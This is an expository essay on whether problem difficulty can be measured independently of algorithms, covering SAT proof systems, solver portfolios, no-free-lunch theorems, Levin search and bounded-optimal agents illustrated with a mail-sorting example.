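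A pigeonhole formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. With 20 holes, it has 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 4,221 clauses. The formula is obviously unsatisfiable, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that its shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n. A resolution-based solver therefore takes exponential time on these formulas, however it picks the next variable.

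Cutting planes, the method that mixed-integer solvers use to remove fractional solutions, also gives a way to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. Let p, q and r each be 1 if a particular pigeon is in the first hole, and 0 otherwise. The clauses for that hole become

p + q ≤ 1, p + r ≤ 1 and q + r ≤ 1.

Adding them gives 2(p + q + r) ≤ 3, so p + q + r is at most 1.5 and, being a whole number, at most 1. Two holes therefore hold at most two pigeons, but the other clauses require places for three. With more pigeons, we can introduce them one at a time and repeat the same kind of addition and rounding. The number of steps grows only as n³, roughly in proportion to the size of the formula. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2025), a contest for solvers whose conditions are linear inequalities over variables equal to 0 or 1, uses pigeonhole formulas as its example of why cutting planes are stronger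 than resolution.

Parity conditions produce another reversal. An exclusive-or condition on x and y requires exactly one of them to be true, which means x + y must be odd. Suppose x + y, y + z and x + z must all be odd. Their total, 2x + 2y + 2z, is even, but three odd numbers have an odd total, so the conditions conflict. Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to remove variables one by one, settles any system of n such conditions on n variables in about n³ steps. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that for some families of these systems, written as clauses, every resolution proof is exponentially long. But Gaussian elimination can't use a clause such as "A or B", which isn't a parity condition, so it doesn't help with the dinner party.

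"Stronger" here refers only to the length of the shortest proof. Any resolution proof can be converted into a cutting-plane proof of similar length, but a solver still has to find that proof. Sat4j, an open-source solver, has one version based on resolution and another based on cutting planes. At the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), the resolution version solved 258 of 492 yes-or-no instances and the cutting-plane version solved 219. The resolution version found solutions to 115 satisfiable instances, against 68 for the cutting-plane version, but the cutting-plane version proved 151 instances unsatisfiable, against 143 for the resolution version.

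### Random formulas near the critical ratio

The theorems of Haken and Urquhart concern specially built families of formulas. Researchers also study less contrived formulas, which they generate at random. To generate a 3-SAT formula with c clauses over v variables, we pick three variables at random for each clause and negate each one with probability one half. Every clause rules out one assignment in eight, so formulas with few clauses are almost always satisfiable and formulas with many almost never are.

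In the early 1990s researchers found that the change is abrupt and happens at about 4.26 clauses per variable, or about 1,704 clauses for 400 variables. Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that running times also peak there, for every number of variables tested so far and even for the solvers that do best on random formulas. A common explanation is that a formula with few clauses has so many solutions that a solver soon finds one, while in a formula with many clauses each wrong guess quickly leads to a contradiction. Near 4.26 clauses per variable, solutions are rare and contradictions take a long time to appear.

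The ratio seems to measure difficulty independently of the algorithm, since it is a property of the formula and the peak appears with many different solvers, but the measure is rough. The same paper plots the running times of march_hi, one of the best solvers for random 3-SAT, on formulas with 400 variables. At the critical ratio, the times differ by a factor of more than 100. Part of the spread arises because a solver can stop at the first solution it finds on a satisfiable formula, but must rule out the whole search tree on an unsatisfiable one.

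An abrupt change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Random systems of exclusive-or conditions, each on three variables, show a similar change at about 0.92 conditions per variable. Resolution-based solvers are slow near that point, but Gaussian elimination solves the systems in polynomial time at every ratio of conditions to variables.

### Predicting the running time of a single instance

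Size and ratio leave much unexplained, so other features of an instance might do better. An empirical hardness model is a formula, fitted to data, that predicts how long a given solver will take on a given instance. Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham built early models of this kind for combinatorial auctions in *Learning the Empirical Hardness of Optimization Problems* (2002). In such an auction, each bid offers a price for a bundle of goods, and the bidder gets the whole bundle or nothing. An airline, for example, may want a take-off slot only together with a matching landing slot. The seller has to solve the NP-hard problem of finding the set of bids with the highest total price in which no two bids share a good.

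They chose one solver, version 7.1 of CPLEX, and held the size of the instances fixed so that it could not explain any differences. In their main data set, each instance had 1,000 bids for 256 goods. They drew 4,500 instances from nine random generators, ran CPLEX on every one, and computed 35 features that take only polynomial time to work out. After dropping redundant features they had 25 left, and fitted

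log₁₀(running time) = w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + w₂₅f₂₅,

where the f's are the features and the w's are weights chosen to minimise the squared error. With the logarithm, a prediction that is wrong by a factor of ten counts equally for a one-second run and a one-hour run. They fitted the weights on 80% of the instances and tested the formula on the rest.

Across all the data sets, running times ranged from 0.01 seconds to 22 hours. The true range is wider, because the researchers stopped the longest runs. On new instances, the formula predicted 93% of running times to within a factor of ten. Adding products of pairs of features reduced the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 1.5.

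The most informative feature was the share of pairs of bids that conflict. Another useful feature came from allowing the seller to accept fractions of bids, which turns the problem into a linear program. The feature measures how far that program's solution is from whole numbers. CPLEX also uses these linear programs to guide its search, so the feature might be less informative for a solver that works differently.

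Leyton-Brown, Hoos and Hutter later applied the method to SAT, using 138 features. For the solver march_hi on random formulas at the critical ratio, predictions of running time were typically off by a factor of 3.6. The best predictors included the number of clauses satisfied in a short run of a simple trial-and-error solver. The model therefore partly predicts one algorithm's performance by briefly running another. A related model predicted whether a formula at the critical ratio was satisfiable with 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

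Leyton-Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical model describes particular algorithms and cannot cover ones not yet invented. They widened the model's scope by treating a solver's settings as extra features. CPLEX had 76 settings, which give more than 10⁴⁷ versions of the program even on a coarse count. For new settings on new instances, the typical error in predicted running time was a factor of about three.

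### SATzilla and the virtual best solver

A program can choose between several solvers if it has a model of each one's running time. SATzilla, which Leyton-Brown, Hoos and Hutter developed with Lin Xu and others, is a portfolio, a program that contains several solvers and decides which to use. The original version computes the features of a new formula, predicts each solver's running time, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. Later versions first run a few solvers briefly in case the formula is easy, and the more recent ones learn which solver to choose without predicting running times.

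SATzilla won five medals at each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT Competitions. In the 2012 SAT Challenge, it came first in three of the four categories it entered and second in the other. It solved 531 of 600 industrial formulas with a limit of 900 seconds, while the best rival entrant solved 499. Leyton-Brown and colleagues note that even solvers with poor average performance can be useful in a portfolio.

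The natural upper limit for a portfolio is the virtual best solver, a hypothetical program that picks the most efficient entrant for each instance. CRIL, the French laboratory that runs the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, describes it as a perfect oracle. Organisers can calculate its score from the real entrants' results.

| Contest and category | Instances | Solved by best entrant | Solved by virtual best solver |
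|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Challenge 2012, industrial | 600 | 531 | 568 |
| Pseudo-Boolean 2025, yes-or-no | 502 | 406 | 468 |
| Pseudo-Boolean 2025, optimisation | 555 | 358 | 439 |
| Pseudo-Boolean 2026, yes-or-no | 492 | 399 | 464 |
| Pseudo-Boolean 2026, optimisation | 585 | 369 | 444 |

A perfect selector, which runs the best entrant for each instance, would have solved 65 more yes-or-no instances in the 2026 contest than the best single entrant did. Extra hardware made less difference to one solver in that contest, which solved 383 instances on one processor core and 401 on sixteen.

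The winner of the 2025 yes-or-no category, SCIP-NaPS, was a combination of two solvers. Entered separately, SCIP solved at most 294 instances and NaPS 323, while the combination solved 406. Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *Benchmarks selection* lists the solvers that added most to the virtual best solver that year. SCIP-NaPS was first, and LSIPExact was second, with 34 instances that SCIP-NaPS did not solve. The cutting-plane version of Sat4j was third, with nine instances that neither of the others solved, although it had come last among the general-purpose solvers.

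The ranking of SAT solvers also depends on the formulas. AE-Kissat-MAB won the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition overall, solving 327 of 400 formulas (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). It solved 173 satisfiable and 154 unsatisfiable formulas, but CaDiCaL-SC2025 came first on the unsatisfiable ones, solving 161.

The 2026 winner combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a symmetry-breaking tool, and solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by a Karlsruhe research group that also competed. Pigeonhole formulas show why such a tool can help. Swapping two pigeons leaves the formula unchanged, so a solver without symmetry breaking may explore the same dead end once for every ordering of the pigeons. A symmetry breaker adds clauses that rule out some of these equivalent cases. Haken's theorem does not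 apply to the enlarged formula, because resolution cannot derive the added clauses from the original formula.

### Does picking the best solver make the ranking objective?

A portfolio that runs k solvers in turn is itself a single algorithm, and it can be used without knowing in advance which solver is fastest. It takes about k times as long on each instance as the best of those solvers would alone. This factor can matter a great deal in practice, but it doesn't turn polynomial growth into exponential growth. A portfolio of a resolution-based solver, a cutting-plane solver and Gaussian elimination solves both pigeonhole formulas and pure exclusive-or systems in polynomial time, so neither family is hard for it.

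A ranking of instances by the portfolio's running time is still not objective, because it depends on which solvers are in the portfolio. If every solver relies on resolution, a pigeonhole formula with 20 holes is much harder than a random formula with 400 variables at the critical ratio. Adding a cutting-plane solver to the portfolio makes the pigeonhole formula the easier of the two.

If the virtual best solver included every possible algorithm, every instance would be trivial, because some program has its answer stored in advance. Real contests can move partway towards this by admitting specialised solvers. DivingFalconSolver, an entrant in the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, handles only market split problems. It attempted only nine of the optimisation instances and solved five. As a contest admits more solvers of this kind, its virtual best solver shows less about what any general method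 can do.

The organisers faced this question when they decided to limit the number of easy instances in 2026. Pseudo-Boolean Competition states that an instance is easy "for an algorithm", and that the most sensible general definition, that at least one algorithm can solve the instance within low complexity bounds, is of no use in a contest. The organisers instead counted a yes-or-no instance as easy if each of four representative solvers from 2025 could solve it within 60 seconds. By this test 7,430 of 20,906 instances were easy, and a different choice of solvers would have given a different number.

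Many of today's leading solvers also share code, so they are not an independent sample of possible methods. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* reports an award to Armin Biere for solvers whose code has formed the basis of many SAT Competition winners. Both the 2025 and 2026 winners build on Kissat, one of his solvers. If several solvers fail on the same formula, the cause may be a weakness they share.

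The collection keeps changing too. Biere compared 25 past winners, the oldest from 1992, on the same hardware and concluded that solvers are still getting faster. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), an AI system called SATLUTION rewrote solvers using only code and formulas from the 2024 competition. In the research team's own test, the rewritten solvers outperformed the human-designed winners of 2025 on that year's formulas. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists separate awards for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in 2026.

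Timing each instance on its best solver ranks the instances by difficulty, but only relative to the solvers known today. This is often what a user needs, since she can run only existing solvers. The ranking is also evidence about the problem itself when very different methods all fail on the same family of formulas, as they have so far on large random formulas near the critical ratio. This evidence is weaker than a lower bound because a new method could overturn it. No-free-lunch theorems don't provide such a bound for the formulas people want to solve, because they average over all possible objective functions.

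How hard a formula is for a bounded agent depends on the procedures the agent can run. A formula that is hard for every resolution-based solver may be easy for someone who notices that it describes more pigeons than holes. Only experiments with people can show which formulas they find hard.

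## Attempts to measure difficulty without naming an algorithm

In *What Makes an Optimization Problem Hard?*, Macready and Wolpert (1995) asked whether some optimisation problems are harder than others regardless of the algorithm, or whether difficulty exists only relative to particular algorithms. They answered that no problem is harder than any other when difficulty is averaged over all possible algorithms, but that some classes of problems are harder than others when each class is judged by the algorithm that suits it best.

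They use "problem" to mean a single function that gives each candidate solution a value, so their problems would usually be called instances, and their classes are sets of instances. The function is a black box, so an algorithm can ask for the value of any candidate but learns nothing else about the function.

### Four places to drill

Suppose a farmer is looking for water and can drill at four sites, A, B, C and D, which lie in a row. Each site is wet or dry, so there are 16 possible maps. An algorithm picks a first site, then chooses each later site based on the results so far. It has four choices for the first site, three for the second after each of two possible results, and two for the third after each of four possible pairs of results. That makes 4 × 3² × 2⁴ = 576 algorithms.

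If only A is wet, 144 of the 576 algorithms drill there first, and another 144 do so on each of the second, third and fourth attempts, so the average is 2.5 holes. The average is the same if only C is wet, because swapping the site labels leaves the full list of algorithms unchanged. With two wet sites the average is 5/3 holes, whether the sites are neighbours or at opposite ends of the row. For N candidates, m of which are best, the average number of attempts is (N + 1)/(m + 1).

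Maps with more wet sites are easier even by this measure, so the first answer needs a qualification, which Wolpert and Macready (1997) supplied in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. For a fixed function, the share of algorithms that see a given collection of values depends only on how many candidates have each value, not on where those candidates lie.

The average over all algorithms is easy to calculate if we know how many candidates are best, but we seldom know this before solving the instance. It is also a poor guide to action, because no agent picks its algorithm at random from all possible ones. With ten sites there are about 10²²⁵ algorithms, and most follow no sensible plan. Wolpert and Macready suggest using the average as a benchmark. A farmer with four sites who drills three dry holes before finding the only wet one has done worse than three quarters of all algorithms.

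### The no-free-lunch theorem

We can also fix the algorithm and average over the maps. Six maps have exactly two wet sites, which are neighbours on three of the maps and apart on the other three. The table gives the average number of holes for two drilling orders.

| Order of drilling | Wet sites are neighbours | Wet sites are apart | All six maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
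| B, C, A, D | 4/3 | 2 | 5/3 |

Starting at B pays off when the wet sites are neighbours, and it costs exactly as much when they are apart.

The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. It assumes a finite set of candidates, a finite set of values, and algorithms that never evaluate the same candidate twice and receive only the values of the candidates they evaluate. If we average over all functions from candidates to values with equal weight, every algorithm performs equally well after any given number of evaluations, by any measure that depends only on the values found. This is because, in this average, the values already found carry no information about the rest. Whatever the farmer has found so far, each remaining site is wet on exactly half of the maps that fit the results. An algorithm that moves towards higher values therefore finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that moves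 towards lower values.

Two algorithms with the same average performance can still carry different risks. Wolpert and Macready point out that one might beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it only slightly on many.

The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, with equal weights, it holds for a set exactly when the set is closed under permutation. A closed set that contains a function also contains every function made by reshuffling the same values among the candidates. The six maps with two wet sites form a closed set, but the three with neighbouring wet sites do not, since moving the water from B to C turns the map with A and B wet into one with A and C wet. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of maps on four sites are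 closed. They also proved a version for unequal weights, in which all reshufflings of a function must be equally probable.

*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) tests small sets of binary functions, finds that some groups of algorithms do better than others, and presents this as a challenge to the no free lunch theorem. The theorem predicts such differences on a set that is not closed under permutation. They can't occur on a closed set whose functions are weighted equally, unless the comparison counts something other than distinct evaluations.

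### Why the theorem counts evaluations

Wolpert and Macready ignore repeated evaluations because the number of repeats depends in a complicated way on both the algorithm and the function. If one of four sites is wet, a farmer who picks a site at random each time, forgetting which ones have been tried, needs four holes on average to find it. A farmer who remembers needs 2.5. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't cover algorithms that revisit candidates, because of these repeats.

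The theorem does not count machine time, so an algorithm that computes for a year before each evaluation ties with one that chooses at once. Wolpert and Macready also exclude branch and bound, the family of methods that skip whole regions of solutions, because it uses the costs of partial solutions. The theorem does not cover the Hungarian method, Held–Karp or simplex either, because they use the charges, distances or coefficients directly.

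Real problems are seldom black boxes. In a travelling-salesman problem with 20 cities, a table of 190 distances determines the lengths of all 6.1 × 10¹⁶ tours. If each distance is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, there are 10⁵⁷⁰ possible tables. If each tour could instead have any whole-number length from 1 to 20,000, the number of possible assignments would have more than 10¹⁷ digits. No set of cities could therefore produce more than a tiny fraction of the functions in the uniform average. In a real instance, swapping two neighbouring cities changes only a few legs of the tour, so similar tours tend to have similar lengths. Igel and Toussaint prove that a set of functions is not closed under permutation if the values of neighbouring candidates always differ by less than the most extreme values do.

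Wolpert and Macready accept that nobody faces a uniform mixture of functions, but reply that structure helps only someone who knows what it is and chooses an algorithm to match. This seems right. For example, the farmer has a reason to start at B if they know that water comes in neighbouring pairs, but not if they know only that it comes in some pattern.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, replace the uniform average over functions with one that favours simple functions. They object that nearly all functions in the uniform average are random, meaning that no program much shorter than the full list of their values can produce them. They instead weight each function f by 2 to the power of −K(f), where K(f), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Under this weighting, some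 algorithms do better than others on average.

The gain is limited. Whatever the algorithm, the expected number of evaluations needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of candidates. This is because of functions that are 0 everywhere except at one "needle", which are simple to describe but hard to optimise. With a million candidates, describing such a function takes about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead, compared with about a million bits for a random function with values 0 and 1. Finding the needle still takes 500,000 evaluations on average.

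Everitt and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. The constant in one of their bounds could be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for an algorithm that takes 100 bits to describe, which would still allow good algorithms at realistic problem sizes. A practical drawback of the weights is that no program can compute K(f) for every function.

### When there is no best algorithm

Macready and Wolpert's second answer is to measure the difficulty of a class by the performance of the best algorithm for it. This measure can't distinguish between single maps with water, because the best algorithm for each one drills at a wet site first, so every such map has difficulty 1. The best possible average is 2.5 holes for the class of maps with one wet site, and 4/3 for the class with two neighbouring wet sites. An agent that knows which class it faces can use this measure, because it also identifies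 the best algorithm for that class.

Among 576 algorithms, at least one must be best, but complexity theory deals with infinitely many programs and inputs, and there a best program may not exist. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, proved in 1967, states that for any computable speed-up, such as from t steps to log₂ t steps, there is a problem for which every program can be improved by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. The improved program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end. With the logarithmic speed-up, if the first program takes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps on an input, a number with nearly 20,000 digits, the next three programs take at most 65,536, 16 and 4 steps, unless the input is one of the exceptions.

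Asperti, in *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework*, says the main consequence of Blum's speedup theorem is that algorithmic problems have, in general, no inherent complexity. The qualifier "in general" matters because Blum constructed his problems to have no fastest program, and the theorem doesn't show that tours or assignments behave the same way. Hutter (2002) notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the faster programs also get longer, and that no algorithm can generate the whole sequence of them. The theorem doesn't undermine classes such as P either, since a problem can belong to P without having a fastest program.

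### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin published an algorithm that finds solutions as fast as any other algorithm, up to a constant factor, if proposed solutions are quick to check. By his account, he adapted an idea from Andrei Kolmogorov, who had defined how much information an object contains by using a universal algorithm, which can run any program.

Suppose we want to assign true or false to each variable in a formula so that the formula is satisfied. Levin's search runs every possible program in parallel, giving each program of l bits about 2⁻ˡ of the time. It checks each output against the formula and stops when one satisfies it. If some program of l bits would find a solution in t steps, including the check, the search succeeds within about 2ˡ × t steps.

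The factor 2ˡ depends on the program, not the formula. So if any program finds solutions to all satisfiable formulas in polynomial time, Levin's search does too, and we could run it today without knowing which program that is. But the factor is enormous for all but the shortest programs.

| Length of the best program | Factor | Levin's search, if that program takes a microsecond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
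| 20 bits | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 1,000 bits | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁸⁷ years |

Levin's search can be slower than a given algorithm by a factor exponential in the length of that algorithm's program. This factor is enormous for modern SAT solvers, which run to thousands of lines, since even 125 characters of text take up a thousand bits. *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) studies whether the dependence on program length could be polynomial instead. *On Optimal Inverters* notes that Levin's search also never halts when there is no solution, so it would run for ever on an unsatisfiable pigeonhole formula.

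Hutter replaced the factor with 5, even for problems whose answers are not quick to check, such as multiplying two matrices. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time bound. It spends another tenth computing those bounds for the given input, and the rest running the program with the best bound so far. Blum's theorem doesn't apply to the algorithm because it considers only programs with such proofs.

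On large inputs, Hutter's algorithm takes little more than five times the proven time bound of the best provably correct program, provided that the bound is quick to compute. It also has a fixed delay that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. By Hutter's formula, a proof of 1,000 bits adds more than 10³⁰² steps. He calls the constants "tremendous" and presents his result partly as a warning about statements that leave constants out.

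### Printing the answer

The minimum running time for a single instance is not a useful measure of its difficulty, since some program has the answer stored and only needs to print it. The minimum program length fails because it ignores running time. A few lines of code for exhaustive search eventually solve every instance, so no instance is much harder than another by that measure.

Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, combine the two quantities. They define the difficulty of an instance as

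D = the smallest value, over all programs p that solve the instance, of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p),

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and t(p) is its running time on that instance. This is the logarithm of the time in which Levin's search would finish p, since the logarithm of 2ˡ × t is l + log₂ t. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

They also require a solution to include a certificate, which is a proof that the answer is the best one to within a chosen precision ε. A checker must be able to verify the certificate in time polynomial in its length. Their example is to maximise 3x² + x for x between −1 and 1, with ε = 0.001. The answer is x = 1, so without this requirement the program "print 1" would count as a solution. A sketch of a certificate runs as follows:

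- The derivative is 6x + 1, which is zero only at x = −1/6.
- A maximum can lie only where the derivative is zero or at an end of the interval, so the candidates are −1, −1/6 and 1.
- The function's values there are 2, −1/12 and 4, so the maximum is at x = 1.

### How tight are the bounds?

Alpcan and colleagues prove three upper bounds on D and one lower bound. The first upper bound comes from exhaustive search over a grid of candidates. In the example, a spacing of 0.001 gives about 2,000 points, so the bound is roughly k + log₂ 2,000, or k + 11 bits, where k is the length of the search program. Reducing the spacing to one millionth would add another 10 bits.

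The second bound comes from a program that prints the answer and its certificate. If these take 300 characters of 8 bits each, D is at most 2,400 bits plus a small constant. This bound could be the tighter of the two, even though it looks much larger, because the first includes k, the length of a program that must build the grid and write out all its comparisons as a formal proof. Alpcan and colleagues don't calculate k, and it could easily exceed 2,400 bits.

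The lower bound holds because checking a certificate requires reading the whole instance, as the last constraint might rule out the proposed answer. If checking a certificate of n bits takes at most dn^q steps, then D is at least (1/q) log₂(s/d), where s is the length of the function and constraints in bits. The example takes about 16 characters, or 128 bits, to write, so with q = 2 and d = 1 the lower bound is 3.5 bits. The true difficulty could be anywhere from a few bits to a few thousand.

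The third upper bound relates the difficulty of a single instance to the running times studied in complexity theory. If an algorithm provably solves every instance of a problem, then D for each instance is at most the logarithm of the algorithm's running time, plus terms for the proof and for showing that the instance belongs to the problem. For the assignment problem with the Hungarian method, this logarithm is about 13 bits at n = 20 and 30 bits at n = 1,000. For the tour problem with Held–Karp, it is about 29 bits and 1,020 bits at the same sizes. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that any particular tour instance is harder than an assignment instance.

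### Stored knowledge and searched-for knowledge

Alpcan and colleagues add the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time because a program can either store information or search for it. Before solving the example, we know only that the best point is one of 2,000, so finding it gives us log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits of information. A program can store those 11 bits and skip the search, or leave them out and try 2,000 points, which adds 11 bits to the logarithm of its running time. The total is about the same either way, unless the best point has an unusually short description.

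The same exchange works for certificates. A program can store a solution of m bits and print it, which adds about m bits to the program's length. Or it can check all strings in order of length until it finds a valid solution. There are fewer than 2^(m+1) strings to check, so this adds about m to the logarithm of the running time, plus a smaller term for the time each check takes. Specialised methods have more knowledge built in than general ones such as exhaustive search, and need less time.

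At this exchange rate, the logarithm of Held–Karp's running time at n = 20 is about 31 bits lower than that of exhaustive search, which is equivalent to four characters of code. If the Held–Karp program is 300 bits longer, or about 38 characters, exhaustive search has the lower total for every instance with fewer than about 80 cities. At 80 cities, exhaustive search takes more than 10¹¹⁸ steps, so the total does not measure how long a user would have to wait.

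The choice of programming language matters too. Alpcan and colleagues call it inessential because switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of every program by at most a constant. This argument works well when instances grow without limit, but for one small instance the constant can be larger than everything else in the total. In a language with a built-in command that maximises quadratic functions and produces the certificate, their example would have almost no difficulty by this measure.

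The certificate also means that D includes the work of proving a solution optimal, which the user may not need. A driver may find the shortest tour in seconds with a simple heuristic and never be able to prove that it is the shortest. Alpcan and colleagues list solvers that accept some risk of imprecision as a topic for future work.

### Can an agent use the measure?

D is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. For i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can run every program of length l ≤ i for 2^(i−l) steps. The first i at which some program outputs a certified solution is D, rounded up to a whole number. But this procedure, a form of Levin's search, takes roughly 2^D steps or more and measures an instance's difficulty only by solving it. Alpcan and colleagues leave open how to approximate D with limited resources.

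An agent deciding whether to start on a problem instance needs an estimate of how difficult it will be. The statistical models of Leyton-Brown and colleagues provide one, but only for a particular solver.

D also counts the full length of every program, as if the agent had to find each one from scratch. An agent that already has Held–Karp installed has done most of that work. A more useful version would count only what the agent still has to find, which would make the measure relative to the agent.

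LevinTS, an algorithm from *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), works this way. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as the moves that solve a puzzle. In place of 2⁻ˡ it uses a policy, which gives each sequence of actions a probability and can reflect what the agent has learned. The number of positions it examines is at most about the length of a solution divided by the solution's probability. If there are four possible moves at each step and the agent has no idea which is best, a 20-move solution has a probability of 4⁻²⁰, and the bound is about 2 × 10¹³ positions. If the agent's policy gives the same solution a probability of one in a thousand, the bound is 20,000.

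## A mail-sorting program: choosing the best program for a machine

Even a good answer can be worthless to an agent if it comes too late, so to judge an agent we have to weigh the quality of its answers against the time they take. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed doing this by judging the agent's whole program instead of its individual actions. They asked which program works best on the machine the agent has, and answered this for a machine that sorts mail.

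### Four kinds of rationality

Economists and philosophers usually call an agent rational if it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Russell and Subramanian call this perfect rationality. No real agent has it except in trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time.

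AI researchers had mostly studied what the paper calls calculative rationality, in which an agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

One remedy, proposed by the statistician I. J. Good in 1971, is for agents to maximise expected utility while taking into account the time and computation that deliberation takes up. Russell and Subramanian call this metalevel rationality. For each decision, such an agent carries out whichever computations lead to the best result in the time available. But working out which computations those are is often harder than making the original decision.

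Bounded optimality, the standard they prefer, applies to programs. A bounded-optimal agent runs a program that does at least as well as any other program its machine could run. Any computation that decides what to compute is part of the program, so it takes time on the same machine.

### The definition

An environment E consists of a set of states, a rule for how the state changes after each action, and a rule for what the agent observes in each state. A utility function U assigns a number to each complete history of states. It represents what the designer wants, and the agent's program need not contain it.

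A machine M runs a program l one time step at a time. In each step it receives an observation, carries out a limited number of instructions and produces an action, which may be to do nothing yet. The environment E keeps changing while the program computes. Running l on M in E therefore produces one history, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of that history. If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, V is the average utility over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities.

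A program l* is bounded-optimal for M if

V(l*, M, E) = the largest value of V(l, M, E) over all programs l that M can run.

Perfect rationality requires the best of all possible rules for turning observations into actions, including rules that no program on M could follow in time. Restricting the choice to programs that run on M guarantees that some agent can meet the standard. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 2²⁶ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results against a given set of opponents, but nobody knows which.

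### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

The mail-sorting problem is small enough to solve exactly. The machine scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several rules for reading postcodes, in practice neural networks of different sizes. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which here is the probability that it picks the right bin. A program is a fixed sequence of rules. The machine runs them in order until the next letter arrives or the sequence ends, then follows the finished rule with the highest quality.

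The paper's example has three rules. The fast one takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. If a letter scores zero when no rule has finished, these are the best programs:

| Time until the next letter | Best program | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 seconds | fast | 0.2 |
| Exactly 6 seconds | medium | 0.5 |
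| Exactly 10 seconds | slow | 0.7 |
| 4 or 10 seconds, equally likely | fast, then slow | 0.45 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds | medium, or fast then medium | 0.25 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 20 seconds | slow, or fast then slow | 0.455 |

When the deadline is known, the best program is always a single rule, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest q − ct, where q is the rule's quality and t is its running time.

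When the deadline is random, running rules in sequence can be better than running any single rule. In the fourth row, the slow rule alone is worth 0.35 because it finishes for only half of the letters. Running the fast rule first provides a fallback for the other half, and the slow rule still finishes after 9 seconds.

Russell and Subramanian use the deadline in the fifth row. A program that runs the fast rule and then the medium one has only the fast rule's answer if the next letter arrives between 2 and 7 seconds, which has probability 0.5. It also has the medium rule's answer if the letter arrives between 7 and 10 seconds, which has probability 0.3. Its average quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The medium rule alone has the same average quality, since it finishes for half of the letters. Such ties arise because each rule's quality is exactly a tenth of its running time.

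With many rules, finding the best sequence becomes an optimisation problem. There is always a best sequence that runs its rules in order of increasing quality, so we only need to decide which rules to include. For 40 rules, this leaves 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possibilities. Russell and Subramanian avoid checking them all by storing the best value of any sequence that ends with a given rule at a given time, much as Held–Karp stores partial routes. This takes about n²L steps for n rules whose running times add up to L. For 40 rules that take 1, 2, …, 40 seconds, that is about 1.3 million steps.

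Russell and Subramanian tried this in a simulation with 40 such networks, assuming that a network running for t seconds has accuracy 1 − e^(−0.9t). The sorter worked best at about six letters a minute, with random gaps between letters. At that rate the best sequence scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the gaps became more variable. The 7% depends on the assumed accuracy curve, which they did not measure on real networks.

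The designer also has to know how good each rule is. If the machine learns its rules from examples, each learned rule may be up to ε worse than the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality may be off by up to ε′. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program is at most ε + 2ε′ worse than the best one. If ε is 0.02 and ε′ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04.

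"Best" here means best among fixed sequences of rules. A program that picked a rule to suit the handwriting, as SATzilla picks a solver to suit a formula, might sort more letters correctly. The proof doesn't cover such programs because the simple machine in the example can't run them.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality depends on small details of the hardware. With a deadline of exactly 6 seconds, the medium rule is best, but on a machine 20% faster, the slow rule finishes in 5.8 seconds and becomes the best.

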